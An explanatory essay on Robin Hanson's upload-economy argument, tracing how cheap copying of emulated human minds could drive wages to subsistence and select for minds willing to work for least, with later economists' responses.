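# Robin Hanson's upload economy: would competition among copied minds erode human motives?

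## What is an upload economy, and where did Hanson's argument come from?

An upload economy is a hypothetical economy in which uploads do most of the work. An upload is a computer model of a particular human brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. No one has made one. The idea interests economists because software is cheap to copy. Whoever owns the upload of a skilled lawyer could make a thousand more for the cost of the hardware to run them. Robin Hanson, then a graduate student and later an economist at George Mason University, worked through the consequences in a short magazine article, *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He argued that copying would push wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy, and that the uploads in this economy would descend from the few people whose motives suited those conditions. He returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em* (2016),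 where he called uploads "ems", short for emulations.

In Hanson's argument, a population of uploads drifts away from ordinary human values even if every copy is perfectly faithful to its original. This challenges the expectation, held by several writers who took uploading seriously in the early 1990s, that uploads would go on wanting roughly what people want.

### Copying a brain without understanding it

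As Hanson described the procedure, researchers would first study the brain's small parts, which might be synapses, cells or clusters of cells. Each part has a limited number of internal states and ways to affect its neighbours, so the researchers need a rule for each kind of part that gives its next state from its present state and the signals reaching it. They would then take one person's brain apart, record every part with its state and connections, and run the rules on a computer. If the rules are good enough, the model will respond to input as the original brain would, without having to match it in every detail.

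Hanson thought that such rules must exist, because physics and biochemistry work locally and brains function much as before after small disturbances. He granted that the rules might be hard to find. The physicist Roger Penrose had suggested that quantum gravity plays a part in thought, which would make the scheme unworkable. Hanson dismissed this idea in a footnote as "extremely unlikely".

Uploading a mind would not require knowing how the brain reasons, remembers or decides. Hanson compared it to porting software, which means moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer can port a program without understanding it, as long as she understands the language it is written in. Designing an artificial intelligence from scratch is more like rewriting the program with no copy to work from. In December 1998, Hal Finney, a software developer who had commented on drafts of the article, compared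 uploading to painting a copy of a Rembrandt, and re-engineering a mind to being Rembrandt.

Hanson mostly avoided the question of whether an upload would feel anything. He expected some people to doubt it, and observed that an upload would have to act as if it felt, since it acts like the original brain. His economic argument depends only on that behavior. An upload that drafts contracts as well as its original competes for the same fees whether or not it has an inner life. The question still matters a great deal for judging whether the resulting world is good. Hanson thought a mind cut off from the world would probably go mad, but supposed that with even crude artificial eyes and fingers it could earn a living at something like mathematics or writing novels.

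Uploads can be expected to have human motives because they are made by copying human brains. Whatever makes a person love her children or resent a rival is copied along with everything else, and engineers who have to copy the brain whole because they don't understand it can't edit it either. Hanson held that people who understood the brain so poorly might add any number of external devices and would still have "the same sort of motivations".

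Others reached similar expectations by their own reasoning. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that the best one could ask for was that humans become their own successors, with any injustice "tempered by our knowledge of our roots". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1994) predicted that people who turned themselves into machines and left Earth were "likely to remain humanly decent", partly because a good reputation is valuable among beings who live indefinitely and forget nothing.

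Vinge and Moravec both had reservations. Vinge worried that humans have inherited a habit of treating competition as deadly, and thought a mind built from nothing might turn out gentler. His worry was that human motives would carry over too well. Moravec came closer to Hanson's problem, since he expected Darwinian selection to decide in the end which of his machine-minds, and which of their deepest principles, survived. But Moravec's minds constantly redesign themselves, which gives selection plenty of variation to work on, whereas Hanson got his result from minds that nobody redesigns.

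### Hanson and the Extropians

Hanson came to the subject from computing. He had degrees in physics and the philosophy of science and, according to his curriculum vitae, worked on machine learning at Lockheed's artificial intelligence centre from 1984 to 1989, then on Bayesian statistics (methods for revising probabilities as evidence comes in) at NASA's Ames Research Center in California until 1993. That year he moved to the California Institute of Technology, where he worked on the design of economic institutions and took his doctorate in 1998. The 1994 article starts from an AI researcher's hunch about which problems are hard, and nearly everything after that is labour economics.

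Hanson's first audience was the Extropians, a loose circle of technological optimists, mostly American. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), traces the group to *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. They coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy. The first issue ran to 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed* by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. An e-mail list followed in 1991, though More gave the date as "1991 or 1992" in a message of June 1999. More and Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1992.

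Bostrom thought the list was perhaps the most important thing the Institute did, and he counted Hanson among the "more thoughtful regulars" in that circle in the mid-1990s. Its politics leaned libertarian, and "spontaneous order" was one of More's founding principles. A reporter for The Observer (1995) who met some of its members in a crowded flat in Culver City, California, found programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, all devoted to what the paper called "boundless growth". These readers did not object to markets or machines, so it is interesting that Hanson told them free copying in a free market would leave most minds poor.

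The magazine's readers already knew about uploading. According to the contents list on the wiki Reboil, it had published David Justin Ross's "Persons, Programs, and Uploading Consciousness" in issue 9 and Ralph Merkle's "Uploading Consciousness" in issue 11. Hanson wanted to know what an upload would earn.

### Two early posts

Hanson had been asking this since at least 31 December 1990. That day, while still at NASA, he posted *Down and Out in Nanoland* (Hanson, 1990) to sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group about nanotechnology. Nanotechnology here meant the hoped-for ability to build things atom by atom. Hanson agreed with the group's enthusiasts that it promised vast wealth, but he made the deliberately outrageous claim that with it "most people may be living near the edge of poverty".

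Hanson divided the future into three ages. In the Replication age, machines that assemble goods from atoms make total wealth grow much faster than the population, and nearly everyone lives better. In the Uploading age, the same machines can take a brain apart and rebuild the person in computer-like hardware. Minds become cheap to copy, and people who wish can multiply faster than wealth does. In the AI age, artificial programs become competitive with human minds, or people learn enough about minds to alter and merge them, and he found it very hard to predict further.

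Hanson places this poverty in the Uploading age. He describes a poor upload as having most of its capital in its own body and spending most of its time managing that capital, because bankruptcy means erasure. It accepts harsh and alien working conditions, and may well die anyway. It might sell its hardware and move to something slower and cheaper, but it can't keep doing this indefinitely, and a mind tuned to one speed may compete badly at a lower one.

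For each age, Hanson asked how he and his readers, the typical person, and the people who hold most of the wealth would fare. In 1990 he could answer that he and his readers lived well, and that the holders of wealth did too. In the Uploading age, people who start out rich and decline to copy themselves may "live like kings", while the typical mind is poor. He also thought the poor copies would end up with most of the wealth, because making copies would be the fastest-growing investment. In an asteroid mine, for example, he guessed that a single mind directing a billion dumb digging machines would do worse than a thousand or a million minds with half as many diggers. People who refused to copy would live comfortably, but they would hold a shrinking share of the economy and no longer drive change.

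Much of the later argument is already here, including the idea that abstainers lose ground without anyone harming them. But Hanson treated copying as a way to invest capital and had no account of wages, and he did not yet claim that the population's values would change. He wrote that some people would "no doubt" choose to copy, and that he might be one of them because he wanted to influence the long-term future. He closed by asking readers where the argument went wrong.

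In his next post, *Lillipution Uploads* (the spelling is his), from May 1992, Hanson (1992) tried to make uploading less repellent to people who pictured disembodied software adrift in virtual reality. He proposed tiny human-shaped bodies with a computer in the skull. He calculated that if a brain model needs *c* × 10¹⁵ bits of memory, the body's height would be 6.8 millimetres multiplied by the cube root of *c*. Because of the cube root, the thousandfold range in the memory estimates he cited, from *c* = 0.1 to *c* = 100, changes the height only from about 3 to about 32 millimetres. At *c* = 1, the bodies would move about 266 times faster than ours. With their processors at full speed, they would each give off 56 watts and "glow like Tinkerbell". Billions of them could live in one office building.

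This whimsical picture bears on the question of motives. Hanson expected uploads to surround themselves with small wooden houses, churches and real plants, because human beings cling to what they know. He called such tendencies remarkably strong but conceded that they could not withstand overwhelming economic pressure. He mentioned the "wrenching" changes that copying would bring but did not elaborate.

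### The 1994 article

*If Uploads Come First*, dated 8 March 1994, examined those changes in six pages of *Extropy*'s thirteenth issue. Moravec, Vinge, Finney and More commented on drafts, and many of the discussions that led to it took place on the Extropians list.

In 1990 Hanson had simply placed the Uploading age before the AI age in his picture of the future. Now he made that order an explicit condition and gave a reason for it. Computer hardware improves steadily, while designing an intelligence may be one of the hardest tasks people ever attempt. Computers might therefore have the raw power of a brain long before anyone knows how to program them to think. If brain scanning and modelling matured in the meantime, uploads would arrive first. Hanson more or less admitted that the evidence was thin. In a footnote, he described the difficulty of AI as his impression from nine years of research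 and added that many AI researchers disagreed.

The condition keeps human labour valuable, which gives investors a reason to pay for uploads. Hanson wrote that if loyal human-level AI had come first, each person would be like someone with a hundred slaves as skilled as himself, with hardly any point in working. The condition also keeps the minds human, since people who cannot design a mind cannot do much to redesign one. Hanson expected the upload era to end when human labour lost its value or the minds stopped being human. Whether uploads would come first is a separate question from what would follow if they did.

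A subsistence wage just covers what a worker needs to go on existing and working. For a human, that is mostly food and shelter; for an upload, it is hardware, energy and cooling. The term defines the wage relative to these costs, however high or low they are. When a member of the Extropians list imagined uploads running on anything from a desktop computer to a grain of sand, Hanson replied in July 1998 that the choice of hardware would determine its size, the size of the first upload population, and perhaps the uploads' speed. His main prediction was still subsistence wages.

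He called that prediction Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply. In a Malthusian economy, population can grow faster than output, so income per head falls towards subsistence. For example, if output grows by 10 percent in a year while the population doubles, average income falls to 55 percent of what it was. Hanson told the list in December 1999 that the question was simply which of the two grows faster. For the last few hundred years output has grown faster, and people have become richer. Uploads could multiply faster than people because a copy can start work at once, while children take a long time to raise and train.

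The remaining term, selection of values, is the growth in the population share of minds whose values lead them to be copied more. By "values" Hanson meant all of a person's preferences, desires and moral convictions, so "motives" would do as well. Suppose a thousand people upload, of whom 990 would never make a copy and ten would do so gladly. If the ten and all their copies double in number every month, after ten months there are 10,240 of them and still only 990 of the others. Willing copiers have gone from 1 percent of the population to 91 percent without anyone's values changing.

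Hanson concludes that if uploads come before human-level AI, their numbers will grow faster than wealth, and wages for both uploads and ordinary humans will fall towards an upload's subsistence level. In his view, most uploads will soon be copies of the few people willing to work for the least, who value life even when it is hard or short. He argues that total wealth will still rise, so it is possible to make almost everyone better off, and that governments should accept uploads, or at worst tax them, rather than delay or segregate them.

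Hanson's predictions of falling wages and shifting values are forecasts, and an economist could test the reasoning behind them without judging whether the outcome is good. His claim that almost everyone could be better off requires a value judgment, because it depends on whether a short, hard life as the millionth copy of a contract lawyer benefits the copy. Hanson thought it would if the copy thought so.

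## Why would cheap copying drive wages down to subsistence?

Hanson explained the fall in wages by imagining an upload who practises contract law. She is neutral about having more people like herself, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The original would keep her job, her spouse and her paintings, while the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thought she might well agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living. That would depend largely on whether a contract lawyer's wages covered some minimum standard of living.

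If contract lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy doesn't need a benefactor to buy its computer. It can borrow the money, repay the loan out of its wages and still be glad to exist. Hanson noted that such a loan might work more like a joint investment, with the lender sharing the risk. Either way, the lenders want a return, and they will keep financing copies as long as wages are high enough to provide one.

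### Two lawyers

Some invented figures illustrate this. Suppose an upload costs $10,000 a year to run, including power, cooling and hardware rental, and human contract lawyers earn $100,000. Two equally good lawyers, Ann and Beth, upload. Ann agrees to be copied whenever the copy will earn at least $5,000 a year above its running costs, while Beth requires $40,000.

At a wage of $100,000, both women agree to be copied, and a copy of Ann could pay its backers as much as $85,000 a year. As copies of both enter the trade, the wage falls. Once it drops below $50,000, Beth's copies leave because they would clear less than she wants. Ann's copies still clear almost $40,000, about eight times what she asks, so more of them are made. Copying stops when the wage reaches $15,000. By then there are far more contract lawyers than before, and nearly all of them are copies of Ann.

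A sensible backer would anticipate this fall in wages. A copy that had promised its backer $60,000 a year based on the old wage would go bankrupt, so both have to plan for the wage after everyone else has made copies too.

In an ordinary labour market, someone willing to work for very little can fill only one post. An employer who needs a thousand lawyers has to pay enough to attract the thousandth. Ann can fill all thousand posts with copies of herself, so her terms set the wage for everyone, even if they are unusual. This is why Hanson needed only "a few such uploads", which he explained in a footnote meant enough of them that they could not conspire to keep wages high. If Ann had no rival with similar tastes, she could limit her copies and charge just under $50,000, the wage at which Beth would re-enter the market, but a second lawyer like Ann would undercut her.

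Ann also has to be competent, because Hanson meant wages per unit of work. If she took twice as long as Beth to finish a contract, having Ann's copies do a year of Beth's work would cost $30,000, which is still cheaper than Beth. If she took four times as long, it would cost $60,000, and Beth's copies would keep the work.

Hanson extended the argument to trades in which no upload is trained. If the wage exceeds an upload's minimum by enough to cover the cost of learning the job, someone will pay for copies to learn it. He expected this to take time, because people learn most jobs by working beside others, and at first most of those others would be human. Uploads with crude bodies would threaten programmers' jobs before janitors'. A large family of near-identical minds might do badly in trades where originality matters, though he thought standardised workers might build a reputation more easily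 in contract law. These obstacles would delay the fall in wages and might prevent it in some trades, but wages would still fall to subsistence in trades that uploads can enter.

### Where the fall stops

Hanson named two limits on how far wages can fall. Wages reach the values limit when almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the current wage. They reach the subsistence limit when uploads cannot live on less, because a lower standard of living would reduce their output so much that their pay would not cover even that standard. Subsistence includes more than electricity. If an uploaded lawyer drafts worse contracts without rest or company, the cost of running her includes both.

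In the example, the values limit is $15,000 and the subsistence limit is $10,000. The values limit depends on who has uploaded. If only people like Beth had uploaded, the wage would have settled at $50,000, and some human lawyers might have kept their practices. The wage would fall to $11,000 if another group of rivals were willing to work for $1,000 above subsistence.

Hanson granted that if typical human values stayed typical, wages would stop falling well above subsistence, since few people who would make productive uploads would work for so little. But he expected copying to fill the population with people who would accept lower wages. His forecast of wages near subsistence therefore depends on his claim that copying would select for such people. Without that claim, the contract-lawyer case shows only that wages fall to the lowest wage at which someone capable agrees to be copied, which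 could be enough to live on comfortably.

### Copying against growth

In December 1999, Hanson told the Extropians list that everything depended on whether population or output grows faster. For many millennia, he wrote, the economy doubled about every 900 years, or less than 0.1 percent growth a year. Human populations can double much faster than that, so incomes stayed near subsistence. More recently the economy has doubled every 15 years, or nearly 5 percent growth a year. He thought copying could outpace even an economy that doubled every year.

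The figures match those in Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, where he fitted growth curves to estimates of world output reaching back two million years. He found that the farming economy doubled every 860 or 909 years, depending on how he combined the curves. The economist Brad De Long had built most of the older output estimates from population figures, assuming that consumption per head had long been roughly constant. The idea that population growth held incomes down was therefore already built into the data, so Hanson's result is not independent evidence that farmers were poor.

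The supply of computers also limits how fast uploads can multiply. Copying a file takes almost no time, but the copy can't work until someone builds a computer to run it, and the computer factories are part of the same economy that the copies are supposed to outgrow. Hanson's later growth model offers a way around this limit.

### The machine-intelligence model

In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), Hanson added workers made of hardware to a textbook growth model. He used "machine intelligence" for uploads and for any artificial program that can do a person's job. Output depends on four things:

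*Y* = *A* × *L*ᵅ × *K*ᵝ × *M*ᵞ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the general level of technology, *L* is labour, *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital, including education. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1 percent more labour yields about 0.25 percent more output. Hanson assumed the three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling all three inputs would less than double output.

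Ordinary computers complement people in this model. An increase in *M* makes an extra worker more valuable, as a spreadsheet does for an accountant. Machine intelligences replace people, so Hanson counted them as labour, with *H* for humans and *U* for machines:

*L* = *H* + *U*

In a competitive market, each worker earns what one more worker would add to output, which is α*Y*/*L*. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers, so *U* is zero and the wage is α*Y*/*H*. This wage rises whenever output grows faster than the human population. Hanson's forecast that pay will later fall is therefore consistent with two centuries of machinery and rising pay.

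Eventually computers become cheap enough for a machine worker to earn its keep. Investors then build machine workers until they earn no more than any other computer would, and the wage becomes

wage = (*i* + *p*) × *P*

where *P* is the price of a computer, *p* is the yearly rate at which that price falls and *i* is the interest rate. This is what it costs to own a computer for a year: interest on the money tied up in it, plus the value it loses. At an interest rate of 50 percent, which would not be strange in an economy growing as fast as this one, a $10,000 computer losing 35 percent a year implies a wage of $8,500. When the price of computers halves, the wage halves too. Hanson pointed out that it could fall below what keeps a human being alive.

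Output, meanwhile, grows much faster. Let *a* be the growth rate of general technology and *h* that of the human population. Before machine workers appear,

growth of *Y* = (*a* + α*h* + γ*p*) / (1 − β − γ)

and afterwards,

growth of *Y* = (*a* + (α + γ)*p*) / (1 − α − β − γ).

Hanson chose values for his model that he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, technology improving by 1 percent a year, population growing by 1.5 percent, and computer prices halving every two years. With these values, growth jumps from 4.3 percent a year to 45 percent, and the economy doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. Growth speeds up because factories can now make labour at a falling price.

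The same equations show how fast the population grows. Since the wage is α*Y*/*L*, the workforce must grow at the rate of output plus the rate at which wages fall, or about 80 percent a year, which doubles it roughly every ten months. The workforce outgrows output by exactly the rate at which computers get cheaper, so wages fall even as output grows. The initial flood of copies would bring the wage down to the cost of a machine worker, and after that it would fall only while computers kept getting cheaper.

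Hanson tried several variations. If customers insist on human service for some jobs, perhaps because a real waiter confers status, and those jobs keep 5 percent of output, the economy doubles every 27 months and human wages again rise with it. In another version, he ranked jobs by how large an advantage humans have over computers and had machines take over the jobs with the smallest human advantage first. Wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices if that advantage has an upper limit, but they can keep rising if it has none and grows steeply enough towards the top of the list. If the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the list as in the job a quarter of the way up, and output per person grows by 22 percent a year, machines could go from doing a quarter of all job types to three quarters in four years.

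These equations have no term for Ann's extra $5,000. Hanson assumed that investors can have as many machine workers as they like for the cost of the hardware, so the wage falls straight to the subsistence limit. That is reasonable for a program with no preferences, but applying it to uploads assumes that enough people will agree to be copied on those terms.

### Would copies stay cheap to run?

Millions of new copies would all need chips, power and cooling, and might bid up their prices, so the running cost might not stay at $10,000 as the lawyers' example assumes. The economist Philip Trammell (2025), in *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, argued that people overlook this when they say nobody will hire them once a robot can do their job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a robot can do a lawyer's work with a kilowatt-hour, the owner of the power station can charge a great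 deal for that electricity. In the simplest case, adding robots is like adding people, and if tools and factories grow in step with the workforce, wages need not change.

Trammell found that wages reliably fall when machines are perfect substitutes for people and there are decreasing returns to scale, which happens when something such as land cannot grow with everything else. Hanson's model has both features. Its computers also keep getting cheaper relative to other equipment, which lowers wages in Trammell's algebra even without a shortage of land. But Hanson assumed these conditions without establishing them. Trammell thinks the drag from natural resources is weak at present, because only a small share of output is spent on them.

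Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any work people do. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to replace the worker, much as in Hanson's model, and labour's share of total income shrinks towards zero. Yet the combined wages of human workers do not fall. To prove this, Restrepo imagines a small group of workers who separate from the economy and produce things the old way, earning their old wages. Because a competitive economy employs everyone where they add most, they must earn at least as much by staying in the wider economy. The proof requires computing power and human skill to be the only scarce inputs. If the group also needs farmland, it has to outbid the machines for it.

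Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, thinks that machines will eventually win that auction. Better technology could hold wages up for a long time, but it cannot improve forever. Even growth of 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ in 30,000 years. Barnett guesses that there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He agrees with the common objection that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, but replies that the job could still pay less than the price of food.

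For Hanson's purposes, the human lawyer and the upload are separate cases. Suppose demand for hardware pushes Ann's running costs up to $85,000 and the wage settles at $90,000. The human lawyer has lost only a tenth of her income, but each copy of Ann has just $5,000 left after running costs. Economists who doubt that wages must collapse give good reasons to think humans might avoid subsistence wages, but those reasons mostly don't apply to uploads, who have to pay for the expensive hardware they run on.

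### Would anyone need so many copies?

Anders Sandberg, a list member who later wrote a technical roadmap for brain emulation with Nick Bostrom, raised this doubt in the 1999 discussion. He thought that runaway exponential growth was rare and brief. Even if uploads spread across the solar system, he expected most of the work to be "easily managed routine" that needed few of them. Large numbers of uploads would be useful in complex, growing fields such as law and consulting, but he thought uploads there were more likely to diversify into new niches, with less competition for resources, than to explode in number.

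Hanson was not sure he had understood Sandberg, but took him to be predicting less demand for intelligent labour, which he called "pretty unlikely". He gave no reason in the message, but his forecast already assumed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI, which keeps human minds in demand.

Weak demand would not keep wages above subsistence. If clients want only 2,000 contract lawyers at $15,000, there will be 2,000 copies of Ann earning $15,000. Fewer minds would live at that level, which matters for judging the outcome, but each would be just as poor. Sandberg's niches would protect wages better if copies found them hard to enter. A trade that takes years to learn might stay well paid until someone pays for a copy to learn it and then duplicates the trained mind.

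Another member of the list suggested that a single upload might handle thousands of jobs at once, which would also reduce the number of minds. But such an upload is still a file that can be copied, and if she earns much more than her hardware costs, someone will want to make another copy.

Copying need not involve much borrowing. In the example, the running costs include rent on the hardware, so a new copy needs only about $830 to cover its first month, which the original could lend. A law against lending to uploads would slow the copying of people who need expensive training or have to buy their machines outright, but it would do little else unless it also banned renting. A ban on copying would stop the process wherever a government could enforce it, though Hanson expected that without a world government or a strong international agreement, some country would allow copying.

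### The 2009 dispute over falling incomes

Hanson later gave a second reason for expecting incomes to fall, which does not depend on uploads. He wrote that incomes must eventually drop, either because people learn to make people faster, "as in brain ems", or because economic growth slows to less than the rate at which populations can grow. He thought growth had to slow because there are only so many atoms within reach. Bryan Caplan, his colleague in economics at George Mason, attacked this second reason on Econlib's blog (2009), arguing that economics is about value, not matter. He asked why a simulated economy couldn't grow by 1 percent a year, or 10 percent, forever once virtual reality works.

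Hanson answered in *Limits To Growth* that an economy doubling every 15 years would grow by a factor of 10²⁰⁰ in ten thousand years, while only about 10⁷⁰ atoms lie within a million light years. Each atom would have to support the equivalent of 10¹⁴⁰ people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10¹⁴⁰ times better. In *Robin's Atoms*, Caplan then imagined a universe containing one person and a perfect virtual reality machine that makes whatever he thinks happen. Caplan asked why we shouldn't say that this man's standard of living is infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asked in reply whether the man would give up half his income for an arbitrarily small chance of playing god, because if he would not, the experience is not worth infinitely more to him.

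Hanson has the stronger argument in this exchange, but he concluded only that economic growth must fall below feasible population growth within a million years. Uploads could bring incomes down as soon as copying became cheap. Caplan's example works against him here, because a computer that can simulate a palace can run another upload instead. The economist Tyler Cowen remarked in the comments that Hanson would probably say virtual people will be the easiest thing of all to produce.

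A few days later, Caplan's *Good News About Subsistence* (2009) conceded the forecast for "flesh-and-blood lives" but offered some consolations. People who have fewer children and invest the savings can keep their descendants rich. Those descendants will be a shrinking minority, but they need not die out. "Subsistence" may also sound worse than it is. It means the average person can afford to raise only two children, and anyone who forgoes a child can spend the money on a lot of fun.

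Mortal workers at subsistence must earn enough to raise their own replacements, so they have some money to spare if they choose not to have children. An upload that does not age needs no replacement, so at the subsistence limit its wage covers only its own upkeep.

### Who gains

Total wealth can rise while wages fall, because each extra copy produces more than it uses up. Suppose clients hire 1,000 human contract lawyers at $100,000 a year each, but would hire 10,000 at $15,000. If copying lowers the wage to $15,000, clients pay $15 million a year for the work of the first 1,000 lawyers instead of $100 million, and the $85 million difference is a transfer from lawyers to clients. The other 9,000 copies each cost $10,000 a year to run and do work that some client values at $15,000 or more, so together they add at least $45 million a year in new wealth.

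Clients collect part of the gain. Hanson expected much of the rest to go to owners of land, shares, computer factories and, above all, loans to uploads. If ordinary people held a balanced mixture of these assets, and uploads spent enough of their wages on repaying loans, most people who never uploaded could "stop working, yet get richer and richer". Hanson suggested that lenders could protect themselves by lending to a whole family of copies at once, or by refusing credit to any copy whose family included a deliberate defaulter.

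Most people do not hold a balanced mix of assets. Their main asset is their ability to work, which is the one that loses value. Hanson proposed that they sell fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds, but admitted that many would not bother and would later ask politicians to fix the mistake. As he had in 1990, he expected people who saved and limited their copying to do well. In 1999 he told the list that a nest egg might grow into "fabulous wealth" for a few descendants.

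By May 2011 Hanson and Caplan nearly agreed on this. In *What the Future Holds* (2011), Caplan reported that both expected wages to fall to subsistence for humans and robots alike, while biological humans lived well on their land, capital and robots. His slogan was "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", after Julian Simon, the economist who argued that growing populations make people richer. ThinkProgress replied in *Bryan Caplan's Case For Socialism* that the slogan should be Simon for capital and Malthus for labour, which it identified as Karl Marx's view of economic development. The correction is fair, because a human who owns nothing but her labour would face the same fall in wages as the robots, and her subsistence costs more than theirs.

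## Which motives would selection favour, and how quickly?

Hanson's forecast of wages near subsistence depends on a population of minds willing to accept them, and he expected selection to produce one. He took the general idea from economists who had applied natural selection to preferences. His 1994 article cites one paper for the claim that if children inherit their parents' values, then after enough generations those values should favour the largest population and the fastest growth that technology allows.

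### Preferences as something that evolves

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, built a model of a steadily growing economy in which population size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that produce the most descendants from the available resources, and the population is as large as the environment can support. People also save a great deal, following the golden rule, which Jason Collins (2013), in *Natural selection and saving*, explains as the saving rate that gives the highest consumption every generation can sustain. They act as if their descendants' comfort counted exactly as much as their own.

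Real people mostly don't save like this. Collins points out that saving in rich Western countries is well below the golden-rule level. In another post, *Consumption and fitness*, he adds that Hansson and Stuart implicitly assume a saver can protect her property and pass it to her children, although violence may often have made saving pointless.

The second paper, by the anthropologist Alan Rogers (1994), *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, works out how impatient selection should have made people. Imagine a mother who gives something up now so that her daughter will benefit on reaching the mother's present age. The daughter shares only half of her mother's genes, so a gene for making this sacrifice spreads only if the daughter gains at least twice what the mother loses. The interest rate at which selection neither rewards nor punishes the sacrifice is therefore the one that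 doubles an investment in a generation, plus an allowance for population growth:

*i* = (ln 2) / *T* + *p*

Here *i* is the interest rate, *T* is the length of a generation and *p* is the growth rate of the population. Rogers took *p* to be about zero over most of human history. With a generation of 28.9 years, he got an interest rate of 2.4 percent a year, which he thought agreed reasonably well with real interest rates. He also found that young adults should be more impatient than their elders.

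The 2 in the formula comes from sexual reproduction. If the daughter were a genetic duplicate of her mother, the 2 would become a 1, whose logarithm is zero, and the first term would vanish. Rogers observed that Hansson and Stuart had reached a different answer because they assumed, "unrealistically", that parents and offspring are identical, but that assumption is realistic for uploads.

Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, showed that Rogers's interest rate does not follow from his model. A 20-year-old mother saving for her newborn would need her money to double in 20 years, which requires a return of 3.5 percent a year. A 30-year-old mother would need it to double in 30 years, which requires only 2.3 percent, and one market rate cannot satisfy both. But Robson and Szentes kept his basic idea that preferences can be derived from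 how each choice affects later generations.

*The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) begins with the case closest to uploads, in which offspring inherit their parent's type unchanged. In its simplest example, selection favours discounting the future at the death rate plus the population growth rate. Growth matters because offspring born earlier can start having descendants of their own earlier.

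In an upload economy this discount would be large. The workforce in Hanson's 2001 growth model expands by about 80 percent a year, so a selected upload would count one copy today as worth 1.8 copies next year. She would be patient only in the sense that she adds no further discount for impatience itself. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), a post to the Extropians list, Hanson expected the "longer time-horizon of asexual reproduction" to win out over the human one. That now looks doubtful, because Robson and colleagues found that under plausible conditions sexual reproduction makes people more patient.

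### Why selection on people looked slow

Hanson thought that familiar human wants, such as comfort, leisure, adventure and friendship, had served growth well in our ancestors' environments. He described Europe's declining populations as a temporary aberration that arose because the world had changed faster than values could. He expected values to catch up after enough generations, perhaps through small minorities who prize very large families. He mentioned the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who he said had averaged nine children per family for a century.

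A group in which each couple has nine children grows 4.5-fold each generation. If it started as one person in 10,000 and the rest of the population stayed constant, it would make up half of the total after about six generations, provided that every child survived, married within the group and kept its values.

Hanson's reassurance was that economic growth had been accelerating and should soon exceed the fastest rate at which people can have babies. Wealth per person would then keep rising whatever people valued, at least until someone invented artificial wombs or raw materials or new knowledge began to run out. His argument required growth to keep accelerating, because a population with nine children per family and 25-year generations grows by about 6 percent a year, slightly more than the nearly 5 percent he later gave for the world economy.

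Growth may also be affected in the meantime. In his doctoral thesis, Collins (2015) simulated Oded Galor and Omer Moav's model of the Industrial Revolution and found that people with a strong preference for many children can undermine the build-up of skills and so destabilise modern growth.

### What copying changes

The most obvious change is speed. Suppose that one clan, meaning all the copies descended from one scanned person, grows by 10 percent in each period while everyone else grows by 5 percent. If the clan starts as 1 percent of the population, there is one member for every 99 outsiders, and each period multiplies that ratio by 1.10/1.05. The clan reaches half the population after

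ln 99 / ln(1.10 / 1.05) ≈ 99 periods.

This takes about 2,500 years if each period is a human generation of 25 years, but about eight years if each period is one month.

The clan's starting size matters little. If it began as one in a million, it would need about 297 periods to reach half, or 25 years if each period lasts a month. A very rare temperament can therefore take over almost as easily as an uncommon one. The size of the advantage matters more. A clan growing by 6 percent per period while the rest grow by 5 percent would need about 485 periods, or 40 years, to go from 1 percent to half.

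Copying also makes inheritance far more reliable, because a new upload starts with all of her original's values. In the example, the clan's advantage disappears if slightly under 5 percent of its members adopt the majority's values in each period, since 1.10 × 0.955 is about 1.05. Human parents with unusual values could easily lose that many children to the surrounding culture.

The third change is that people with money can choose who reproduces. Ordinary selection works only after some lines have left fewer descendants, but a lender can look ahead. In the earlier example of the two lawyers, each copy costs $10,000 a year to run, and Ann wants another $5,000 a year while Beth wants another $40,000. At a wage of $60,000, a copy of Ann could put up to $45,000 a year towards her loan, while a copy of Beth could spare $10,000. A lender who expects the wage to keep falling will turn Beth away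 before any of her copies has failed.

Hanson expected investors to look for "the few capable people with the most extreme and pliable values", because these people would be the most likely to repay. Such an investor cares how much a person earns and how little of it she insists on keeping, not whether she enjoys having copies around.

Hanson also suggested that someone might try to change an upload's values with the equivalent of drugs or torture, restarting her from the same saved state after each attempt until something worked. He did not advocate this, but he thought someone somewhere would do it if it was effective. He hoped that human values already varied enough to make it unnecessary.

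### Sorting first, then drift

At first, selection only needs to change how common each existing mind is, so every value in the population is one that some scanned person already had. Hanson predicted that the values of the few initial uploads willing to work for the lowest wages would soon dominate.

Who those people are depends on who gets scanned. Hanson thought that if scanning cost far more than copying, early uploads might gain so much experience that latecomers could not catch up, and "billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads" might fill almost every kind of job. Many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, people frozen after death in the hope of later revival, because it could be easier to get permission to dissect their brains.

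The winners of a contest among a few dozen people need not be extreme compared with humanity as a whole. The economist Armen Alchian made the same point about firms in 1950, comparing them to runners in a race, where the fastest wins "even if all the competitors loaf" (quoted in Blume and Easley, *Market Competition and Selection*, 2007).

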